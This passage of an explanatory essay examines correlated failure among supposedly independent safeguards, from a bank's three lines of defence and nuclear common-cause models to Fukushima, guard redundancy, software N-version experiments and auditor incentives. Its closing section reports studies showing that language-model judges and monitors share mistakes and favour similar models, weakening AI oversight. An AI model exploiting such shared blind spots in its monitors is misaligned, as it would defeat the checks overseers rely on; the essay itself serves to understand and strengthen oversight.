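The manual also describes a model with two kinds of "shock". A lethal shock disables everything, as the missing record does. After a nonlethal shock, each component fails with a fixed probability, as each line does in the bad culture. The original version had only nonlethal shocks and tended to underestimate how often many components failed together, so its developers added lethal ones. The bank's 3.4% may be too low for the same reason, since a firm with a bad culture can easily have gaps in its records too.

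Nuclear analysts sometimes set a floor for the probability of human error too. Official guidance suggests that the combined probability of several people's errors in one accident should not go below about one in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower figure. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) gives reasons for and against a floor. One reason for it is that existing methods do not explicitly account for some influences, such as safety culture. But analysts who automatically apply a floor treat an accident with two or three chances of recovery like one with four or five, and they learn nothing about how to make the plant safer. Analysts also have not agreed on a value for the floor.

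To lower a floor, a firm has to find out what its layers share. In his lecture notes *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand divides a common cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. Coupling factors are found by looking for similarities, such as the same procedures, software, staff or location. At a bank, a sales bonus might be the root cause of the desk keeping quiet about a bad contract, and the coupling factor would be that risk officers receive the same bonus. The insurer in Zhivitskaya's study removed this kind of coupling factor by moving its risk staff onto the auditors' bonus terms, without changing the first line's pay.

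### A weaker checker who sees different things

Suppose the bank can afford one more checker. One candidate is a fourth line like the others, which misses 10% of problems on average but 70% in the bad culture. The other is an outsider who knows less about electricity contracts and misses 30% of problems, whatever the bank's culture.

Adding the fourth line to the existing lines reduces the joint miss rate from 3.4% to 2.4%, while adding the outsider reduces it to 1.0%. Yet the fourth line would look three times as good as the outsider in a test on a random set of problems. The desk and the outsider alone would miss 3% of problems, which is better than the bank's three lines together.

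Littlewood and colleagues give the formula for two layers, A and B, whose difficulties differ:

P(both miss) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if A and B tend to miss more problems in the same situations. For the outsider it is zero, because the outsider's miss rate is the same everywhere. It would be negative for a reviewer who did best where the lines did worst, perhaps by concentrating on desks that staff keep leaving. If this reviewer missed 20% of problems in the bad culture and 60% elsewhere, the reviewer's overall miss rate would be 56%, yet adding the reviewer to the three lines would bring the joint miss rate down to 0.7%. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, so a board should not count on finding such a reviewer.

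Being different does not by itself make an outsider the better choice. An outsider who missed 80% of problems would leave the bank at 2.7%, worse than the similar fourth line would. The two would be equally good if the outsider missed about 70%. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software. Even if a second method fails on quite different tasks, it can be so unreliable that two versions built by the better method are safer than one built by each. Dung and Mai still think AI safety research should often prioritise less correlated techniques over more reliable ones, and the bank's figures show how that can be right.

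### What the numbers leave out

These calculations are weak because their inputs are made up. Nuclear engineers have estimates to start from. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) tabulates the chance that a checker misses another person's error, and defines five levels of dependence between tasks, from zero to complete. Boards have no such table for risk departments and auditors. Even with good records, the answer can depend on assumptions about how people collected them. In the NRC manual, two reasonable assumptions about how plants test their equipment lead to estimates of joint failure that differ by a factor of about two.

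Measuring θ directly would be harder still. Littlewood and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone could do so for a new program, because it would take many separately written versions of the program. A bank has the same problem, since it has only one risk department. The bank's records are also incomplete. If the desk catches a problem and fixes it, nobody learns whether the risk department would have caught it, and a problem that all three lines missed doesn't appear in the records until it causes a loss.

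The size of the effect depends heavily on the inputs. If the bad culture raised each line's miss rate to 30% rather than 70%, with the average still at 10%, all three lines would miss 0.3% of problems. A defender of the model could accept that rate. A critic could reply that it is still three times the rate for independent lines, and that it arises from a correlation of only about 0.05, which a firm would struggle to detect in a few dozen cases.

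The lines also do not all examine the same problems. Auditors follow a plan that may not reach the energy desk this year. If they looked at only a quarter of the areas where problems arise, and missed a tenth of the problems there, they would miss 77.5% overall. Three independent lines would then let through about 0.8% of problems instead of 0.1%. This increase comes from a gap in coverage rather than shared culture, and more audit work could close that gap.

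Correlated layers can still be worth paying for. With the bad culture, the second and third lines stop 657 of the 1,000 problems that the desk misses. Software experiments also found a benefit from adding layers. Separately written programs failed together more often than they would by chance in Knight and Leveson's test, but combining versions improved reliability on average in every controlled experiment that Littlewood and colleagues knew of. Another layer may not be the best use of the money, though. If the bank halved the share of its problems that arise in a bad culture, from 10% to 5%, its three lines would miss 1.7% of problems, about the same as if it had left the culture alone and added a fourth and a fifth line.

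## Swiss cheese, defence in depth and the limits of redundancy

James Reason developed his theory of accidents after several disasters in the 1980s, including the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Most of the systems involved had elaborate safeguards, so one mistake should not have caused a disaster. Reason asked how several safeguards could fail together, and critics ask the same about the three lines.

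### Where the holes come from

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) separated active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the danger, such as pilots and control-room staff, and their effects are immediate. Latent failures start with designers, managers or regulators and can lie dormant for years. Reason later called them latent conditions, because the decisions behind them need not be mistakes. At the bank, a trader who enters a contract wrongly commits an active failure. If executives cut the validators' budget three years ago, for reasons that seemed sensible then, they created a latent condition.

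One latent condition can weaken several layers. Reason wrote that when senior managers underfund safety, the result may be understaffing in operations, poor training and shoddy maintenance, all at the same time. This is a common cause, although he did not use the term there.

The Swiss cheese picture came later. Reason (2000) described the version that made it famous in *Human error*, where the holes in the slices continually open, shut and move. Holes from active failures tend to close quickly, while those from latent conditions can stay open for a long time. He also wrote that mishaps are "far from being random", because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. Eckhardt and Lee's proof about software depends on much the same observation.

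Reason (1998) addresses correlated failure most directly in *Achieving a safe culture*. The layers in a well-protected system are varied and scattered across the organisation, so only something equally widespread can weaken them all, and he thought culture was most likely to do so. A poor culture leads people to make more errors and break more rules, and it leads managers to create more long-lasting weaknesses. Worst of all, in his view, it leads people to leave known weaknesses uncorrected. His examples include the collapse of Barings Bank.

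He also described how incentives can ruin a safeguard. In the Victorian navy, captains won promotion for gleaming ships, so their crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight. An inspector who also judged ships by their shine would have approved the damaged doors.

Reason went too far when he wrote that "only culture can affect all the 'cheese slices'". The bank's shared price history also affects them all, and it could mislead people even in an excellent culture. His evidence for the strength of culture is also indirect. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, noted that the risk of being on a flight with a fatal accident varied 42-fold between airlines in 1995, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He credited culture with most of the difference, which may be right, but he acknowledged that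 the airlines and their countries also differed in resources.

### The picture people remember

Reason's theory allows for common causes, but the familiar drawing of it does not show them. One of his 1997 diagrams had a triangle below the barriers, containing the workplace and organisational conditions that could weaken them. The 2000 drawing kept only the slices, the holes and an arrow, so readers cannot tell from it whether a single cause, such as a budget cut, made the holes in three of the slices.

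Many people now describe the holes as random. For instance, *Swiss Cheese model* (2019), a page on vliegrampfaro.nl, a website about an air crash at Faro in Portugal, repeats an aviation reference site's description of "randomly-holed" slices. If the holes were random and unrelated, the layers would fail independently.

In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), Perneger tested how 85 people, mostly in health-care policy and quality management, interpreted the drawing. All said they knew the model well. They agreed with his interpretation on about two thirds of 23 items, when guessing would have produced agreement on half. Only 31% recognised that an active error is one of the holes, and 33% that a latent error is.

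When asked how to make the system safer, 89% of Perneger's respondents chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice. This is weak evidence against the worry that the drawing encourages people to add layers. However, the respondents were volunteers, and Perneger did not ask them whether holes in different slices might share a cause. He himself summarised the model by saying that the holes "open and close at random" and cause harm when they line up by chance. He was a specialist who had studied several versions of the diagram, so many other people presumably read it the same way.

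### The critics and the reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, objects that in Reason's model "independence of the barriers is assumed", as is some randomness in whether the holes line up. She considers it a new version of the domino model from the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, calls Reason's model "complex linear" because it adds latent conditions to unsafe acts along a single path, whereas in real systems causes and effects act on each other. Sidney Dekker warns that people who think of a system as separate parts will try to perfect each part and neglect the whole.

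Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), collected these objections and defended the model. They reply that the critics attack the simplified 2000 drawing and ignore earlier versions. They argue that the model does deal with whole systems, since it includes senior decision-makers as well as front-line staff. They value it mainly as a picture that people from different professions can discuss together. They also point out that money is involved, because Reason helped run a consultancy and some rival models have their own consultants.

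Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, written for a volume in Reason's honour, distinguishes the Swiss cheese model from a row of dominoes. The fall of the first domino is enough to bring down the rest, whereas in Reason's model each barrier's failure is necessary but not sufficient for the accident, so any barrier that held would have prevented it. Hopkins concedes that real barriers are "often not fully independent of each other", but says this is "not the fault of the model".

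Leveson seems to be wrong about Reason's theory, in which culture and management can weaken every layer, and right about the way many people use the drawing. But Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason's admission that no crucial experiment could refute the model, which he never intended as that kind of science. A board can use it to start a discussion about common weaknesses, but not to find out how many weaknesses its own three lines share.

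### How engineers test for separateness

Chemical engineers have a stricter way of counting layers, called layer of protection analysis. They take one possible accident at a time, estimate how often its first cause occurs, and list the safeguards that could stop it. A safeguard counts only if it can prevent the accident by itself, it works regardless of what started the accident and which other safeguards have failed, and someone can check that it still works.

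Suppose a storage tank overflows if its level controller fails, which happens about once in ten years. An alarm tells an operator to close a valve, and this fails one time in ten. An automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. With invented but plausible figures like these, the tank should overflow once in 10,000 years:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

Now suppose the alarm and the controller read the same level sensor. If the sensor sticks, the controller overfills the tank and the alarm stays silent. The engineers therefore give the alarm no credit, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years. If the shut-off reads that sensor too, it gets no credit either, and they have to assume an overflow every ten years. This is deliberately pessimistic, since the controller might fail for a reason that leaves the sensor working.

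A bank that used this rule would count a different number of lines for each danger. Validators who test the pricing model on the desk's own price history would get no credit for catching an error in that history, but they could get credit for catching a programming mistake. The bank might have three layers against the programming mistake and only one against the bad data. It could not tell these cases apart using the organisation chart or the 2020 text of the three lines model.

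Nuclear engineers apply defence in depth at five levels. They try to prevent faults, to bring the plant back under control when faults occur, to contain the accidents they designed for, to limit worse ones, and to protect people outside the plant. Within a level they often install duplicate equipment. To check whether the duplicates are independent, they trace what each one needs, such as electricity, cooling water, control signals and maintenance, and look for anything they share. They also imagine a fire or flood in each room and list everything it would disable. The beta factor covers common causes they have not modelled individually.

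A firm could trace shared data, software and bonus rules in much the same way, but beliefs are harder to trace than cables. They are also harder to change. An engineer can move a generator to higher ground, but a bank has no equally direct way to change an auditor's confidence that electricity prices will stay stable.

### One flood at Fukushima

Three reactor cores melted at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan after an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as they should have. Less than an hour later, a tsunami much higher than the plant's defences allowed for flooded the site. It disabled most of the generators, the seawater pumps that carried heat away, much of the switchgear that distributed power and, at some reactors, the batteries.

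The generators were good protection against a random breakdown, because if one failed to start, another could take over, but not against a flood, because most of them stood low down and needed seawater for cooling. A few were air-cooled. Some of these survived in a separate building but were useless because their switchgear was in flooded basements. Another air-cooled generator and its switchgear kept working, and staff used it to save two other reactors.

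The cladding, steel vessel and containment building were also less separate than they look. All three can withstand a great deal as long as something removes the heat from the fuel. Without cooling, the fuel destroyed its cladding and then damaged the vessel, and the rising heat and pressure made the containment leak. The loss of power stopped the cooling and so was a common cause of all three failures, although the barriers share no wiring.

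### When another layer makes things worse

In the arithmetic for the bank's lines, each line's miss rate stayed the same regardless of how many other lines there were, but this may not be true when people do the checking. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure in three ways.

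An added component can introduce a new common cause of failure. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft. Likewise, a new guard might be working for the attackers. People may also shirk because they expect a colleague to deal with the problem, an effect that psychologists have studied in experiments. Finally, people may overcompensate by taking bigger risks because they feel safer.

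All three could happen at the bank. A new review team needs access to confidential positions, and one of its members could leak them. The risk department might skim a proposal because it knows the auditors will look at it later. The desk could ask for a higher limit because three departments now check its trades, and if it gets one, the same mistake will cost more.

Sagan illustrated shirking with invented figures. One guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's chance. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on this choice. Taking off 15% or 5% of each guard's current chance, instead of a fixed 15 points, changes the result completely. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack:

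| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of their chance | Each loses 5% of their chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a site with six guards has no protection. Bunn finds this implausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that guards become useless after the first few. There was no public data on how strong the effect is.

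Bunn also gave reasons why extra people might make each person more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay and fight if there were more of them. A larger force can also require two people for every critical task, which makes it harder for a traitor to act. Similarly, a lone risk officer may find it easier to object to what a profitable desk is doing if the auditors are likely to agree.

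Later theoretical work has clarified Sagan's argument without supplying the missing data. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force and found that common-mode errors could make security fall as the force grew. Shirking by guards wasted effort and made those errors worse. Overcompensation left the system more exposed to this reversal but did not cause it. The finding that security could fall depends heavily on the assumption that the ability to supervise guards stays fixed as their number rises. A firm that hired supervisors along with reviewers might avoid the problem.

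*Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, supports part of Sagan's case. In its model, everyone on a team puts in less effort each time a member is added, which can make the team less reliable. But the added member can make up for the lost effort if relaxing a little already saves people most of the trouble of monitoring, because they then do not relax much further.

So Sagan showed that adding a layer can do harm, but didn't show that it usually does. Bunn suggested getting evidence from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. Guards know when these exercises take place, so they probably shirk less than usual. A bank could get better evidence by planting errors in proposals without warning and comparing how often the risk department catches them when it does and doesn't expect an audit.

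### Layers that hide decay

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people control dangerous systems, saw a different problem with defence in depth. If one layer decays while the others hold, there is no accident, so nobody notices. People under pressure to save time and money can then cut a corner without seeing any harm, because they do not know which corners others have cut. All the layers may therefore weaken over years in which the system seems safe.

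The bank's figures show how effective this concealment can be. If 50 serious problems arise each year and each line independently misses a tenth of them, the bank suffers a loss about once in 20 years. If the risk department is overstretched and misses half, a loss comes about every four years, and the board could easily see nothing wrong for several years. If the desk were the only line and deteriorated as badly, losses would jump from 5 a year to 25, and everyone would know within months.

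This decay could affect only the risk department, in which case it is not correlated failure. But several lines can decay for the same reason, such as a cost-cutting drive, and each can look healthy because of the others. Reason, citing Rasmussen, wrote that defences in depth make a system more opaque to the people who run it. He had noted in 1990 that managers get quick, clear news about production but only patchy news about safety. When the safety news is bad, he wrote, they may blame careless operators and point to the safety devices they have installed. A board could use its three lines as an excuse in the same way.

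The remedy is to watch each layer instead of waiting for losses. At the bank, someone would record which problems the risk department caught, which ones it missed but the auditors caught, and how long each took. This requires people to report their own mistakes. Reason's 1997 chapter describes how British Airways encouraged pilots to do so by promising not to discipline them except in rare cases. Reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while those in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two thirds from early 1993 to early 1995. The airline classified its own incidents, so the fall is weaker evidence than an independent count would be.

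Reason also recommended that the people who collect reports should not impose punishments. This separation encourages reporting, whereas the three lines model uses separation mainly to make the reviewer's opinion credible. A risk department that relies on the desk's candour may struggle to get it if the department also influences the desk's bonuses.

### From equipment to institutions

Fukushima had plenty of human layers as well. The operator had internal reviews, Japan had an experienced regulator, and international experts had reviewed the regulatory system in 2007. The International Nuclear Safety Group, an advisory panel under the International Atomic Energy Agency, considered why these had not been enough, and in 2017 it published *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*, which applies the idea of layers to institutions.

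INSAG quoted the agency's earlier finding that people throughout the Japanese system had assumed the plants were safe. Because operators, officials and others shared this belief, they tended not to challenge it, and improvements came late. The belief weakened several institutions at once, just as the flood disabled several generators at once. INSAG also listed weaknesses in how people acted on outside reviewers' advice, which matter because finding a problem does not fix it.

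INSAG wants three strong and independent subsystems: the nuclear industry, the regulator, and a wide group of stakeholders that includes the public, parliament and the media. The industry has four layers of its own, from the operator's internal checks to international reviews. No single failure or common-cause failure should be able to defeat the whole system. INSAG uses "strong" to mean competent and willing to give and accept challenge.

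INSAG calls this "institutional strength in depth", partly to stress its positive side and partly to avoid confusion with defence in depth for equipment. The IIA was similarly worried about sounding negative when it dropped "defence" three years later, but INSAG still called for independent layers and explicitly raised the risk of common-cause failure.

Inside the operating company, INSAG's scheme looks a lot like the three lines. Workers are the "first line of defence for safety", an oversight group outside the operating hierarchy inspects and assesses, and the board challenges executives. The oversight group reports to the chief executive or chief operating officer, and only exceptionally to the board, so it resembles a second line more than internal audit. INSAG says these arrangements guard against groupthink and bad leadership, which it treats as common causes. It does not explain how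 a company could tell whether they are working.

INSAG is more realistic about the links between institutions. It says that the cultures of the industry and the regulator influence each other, for good or ill, and agrees with the IIA that independence does not mean isolation. It also doubts whether reviews by industry peers are truly independent. This fits the earlier distinction between sharing knowledge and sharing conclusions. A regulator needs regular contact with a plant's operator to learn how the plant works, but it must still be able to question whether the sea wall is high enough.

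The public is the most unusual layer in the scheme. INSAG accepts that most people lack the technical background to judge nuclear safety. It expects them to help mainly by making experts explain themselves publicly, so that the experts prepare more carefully and cannot rely on assumptions that only insiders find obvious. The public therefore resembles the less expert outsider whom the bank could hire instead of adding a fourth line. The comparison has limits, because residents near a plant may have absorbed the same reassurances as everyone else, as INSAG's quotation suggests happened in Japan.

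People also have an advantage over equipment because they can notice a failing layer and make up for it. Reason's 2000 article described aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants with very few accidents, where staff constantly expect failure and control passes to the experts on the spot in an emergency. An auditor who knows that the validators are overstretched can likewise test the pricing model more thoroughly that year, which would make the two lines' failures less correlated. The auditor can do this only if someone admits that the validators are behind. Researchers also picked the organisations Reason described for their good records, so the same habits may be common in organisations that had accidents.

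## Experiments on whether separate checkers fail separately

The miss rates in the bank's calculations are hypothetical, because nobody has measured real ones. Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing firms with three lines to firms with one, either. But researchers have tested several common causes in settings where they knew the right answers, so they could count what each checker missed.

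### Programs from two universities

Nancy Leveson, who criticised the Swiss cheese model, had earlier helped to test whether programs written by different people fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write an anti-missile program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already come through several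 million tests.

The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that independent programs would have done so on 127. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

The students had no shared manager, bonus or office culture to explain this. They came from two universities, but the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both. More likely, some parts of the task were hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and the students named similar parts as the most difficult. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its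 results. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

These results also offer some support for the three lines model. Knight and Leveson's failure counts imply that when one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time. That is about 26 times its usual failure rate of 0.07%, so the correlation is strong. But the other program was still right in about 98% of those cases. A risk department that caught 98% of what the desk missed would be very valuable, even if its failures were far from independent of the desk's.

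Knight and Leveson wrote that the technique might still work, but that it could be less reliable than a calculation based on independence suggests. They had tested one fairly short program, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study despite this limited conclusion, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing the study inaccurately.

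### The same test with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million-input trial, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

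The excess was therefore nearly fourfold, down from tenfold for the students, but this does not show that coding agents are more independent than students. One very poor program failed 10,469 times, and chance overlap between its failures and those of other programs accounts for most of the 115 expected cases. When Ron and colleagues analysed each language separately, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as independence would predict.

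Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a given circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they form a triangle with an angle greater than 90 degrees. Programs in different languages and from different agent systems made this mistake. Of the pairs from the same agent system that could be compared, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from different systems, the figure was still 55%.

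Ron, Baudry and Monperrus also took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and the worst group failed on only 419 inputs, so the effect of the very poor program disappeared. Just under a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, probably because two of their programs shared the circle mistake and outvoted the third. Voting is therefore much less effective against mistakes that several programs share than against individual ones.

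All the programs in both experiments came from one specification, which could be a common cause. Knight and Leveson thought theirs was clear, because they had revised it after an earlier trial, but Ron and colleagues found it ambiguous about how to compare certain angles. The circle mistake does not depend on that ambiguity. Shape of Code remarks that people often blame the shared specification for common mistakes, but reports no known published study that tests this.

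### Knowing that someone else also checks

Unlike a program, a person might make less effort because someone else is doing the same job. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* with 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Alongside two other tasks, the participants monitored an automatic system that diagnosed conditions in reaction chambers. They could check each diagnosis by clicking to see the underlying readings. Some participants worked alone, while the others believed that a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

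On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner each checked 85. Between them, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, but the gap between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant in such a small experiment.

By a rough calculation, if both partners had kept checking 112 diagnoses, picked independently, they would have covered about 137 between them. If each had picked 85 independently, they would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than they actually did. So there is no sign that the partners tended to skip the same diagnoses. The second person added little because both made less effort. This is the shirking Sagan warned about, and it weakens two layers at once without making them tend to miss the same cases.

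The automatic system never failed in that experiment, so the researchers could count checks but not missed failures. Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected the experimenters to judge only the team found 25% fewer failures than participants who worked alone, and two of them together did no better than one person.

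Another group in the 2018 study shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, so a team of two did better than one person. If this holds outside the laboratory, a bank could prevent much of the shirking by recording what each reviewer catches and misses. It would also need these records to notice that one of its lines was deteriorating.

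The three lines model may discourage this kind of shirking. The participants in the control room all had the same job, whereas the risk department and the auditors have different jobs and write separate reports, so each can be held accountable for its own work. The danger is probably greater where duties overlap, for example if validators and auditors both test the electricity pricing model and each group knows the other will test it too.

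### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors must have technical qualifications and can lose their licence for filing false reports, and an audit firm cannot work at the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

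Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this at about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. They changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the cost of the tests.
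- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the back-checks earned more than those whose readings were not.

The researchers also back-checked some of the plants that stayed under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. About 44% of the readings were over the legal limit, but the auditors had reported only about 16% over. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would cost to take the readings properly, so some auditors presumably made readings up.

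Under the new system, about 39% of readings were over the limit, and the auditors reported about 33% as over. False reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. The plants responded by reducing their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

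This is strong evidence that a shared interest can make a checker ineffective, even one who is competent and belongs to a different organisation. The auditors wanted to be rehired by plants that wanted clean reports. A second auditor on the old terms would probably have reported much the same, although Duflo and colleagues did not test this. Changing the terms helped far more than the existing rules on qualifications and rotation had.

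Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. The results also come from one industry regulator in one state, and much of the false reporting was probably deliberate. By contrast, a risk officer whose bonus depends on trading profits may never falsify anything, but may find it easier to believe an optimistic price forecast.

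A bank's internal auditors already have some of the protection that the new system gave, because the board appoints their head and sets their budget. Paying them from outside the bank would be hard, but copying the back-checks would be much easier. The board could have an outsider repeat a random fifth of the auditors' tests, without telling the auditors which ones.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

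Developers increasingly use one language model, called a judge, to grade the work of another. Some use a panel of judges in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake. Language models are convenient for studying correlated failure because researchers can put the same thousands of questions to hundreds of them.

Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to compare their agreement with what independent mistakes would produce. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and they picked at random among the wrong options, both would be right on 64% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, they exceed that level by 15 of a possible 35 percentage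 points, which gives a score of about 0.42. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) uses a measure of this kind, but works with the probability a model gives each option as well as its final choice.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, corrected for accuracy more simply, by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, mostly with nine wrong options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more, but nearly all pairs agreed more often than chance.

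Two unrelated models could, however, both choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating, from all the other models tested, how often two wrong answers to each question coincide. This helps identify pairs that are unusually alike, but it can hide a weakness that all the models share. If every model learned the same misconception from the same web pages, the correction treats it as a property of the question. A company that wants to know how many errors will get past two models should therefore also look at the uncorrected figure.

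The correlation greatly reduces the value of a panel. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, their combined votes carry about as much information as this many independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At the overall average of 0.36, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.8 independent ones. The panel was still more accurate than any of its members.

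The average correlation can also make a panel look safer than it is, because it is a poor guide to how often all the members fail at once. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on a mixed set of questions. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted that all 15 would be wrong on about 0.1% of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3%. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem before they added lethal shocks to their model. Some of the unanimous mistakes may be errors in the answer key, though, since a wrong key makes every competent model look wrong together.

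*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasting, with an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models from different companies. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Forecasters of any kind will also be wrong together when something surprising happens.

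When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, that model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A risk department that checks the desk's valuations against its own pricing model would have the same bias if that model had the same flaw as the desk's.

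Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that under existing standards, a software checker counts as independent if it has separate technical staff, management and funding. Two companies can meet these criteria and still use the same language model. He proposes measuring independence directly, by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from an unrelated source. If the bank's risk department missed 30% of the desk's errors but only 10% of errors planted by an outsider, the ratio would be three, and the board would have a reason to look for shared assumptions. The planted errors would have to be about as hard to find as the real ones, or the ratio would mostly reflect the difference in difficulty.

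### Whether better models fail together more

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure.

Programming tasks gave the opposite result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by stronger models were less likely to fail on the same tests as programs by other models. The weaker models often made the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, and the stronger ones avoided them. However, the study did not include the largest models of the time, and it left out problems that most programs failed badly, where strong models may well fail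 together.

So correlation does not always rise with capability, and it probably depends on which mistakes are left. Once a model stops making careless errors, the remaining ones may come from gaps in the training data that other good models share, or they may be specific to that model.

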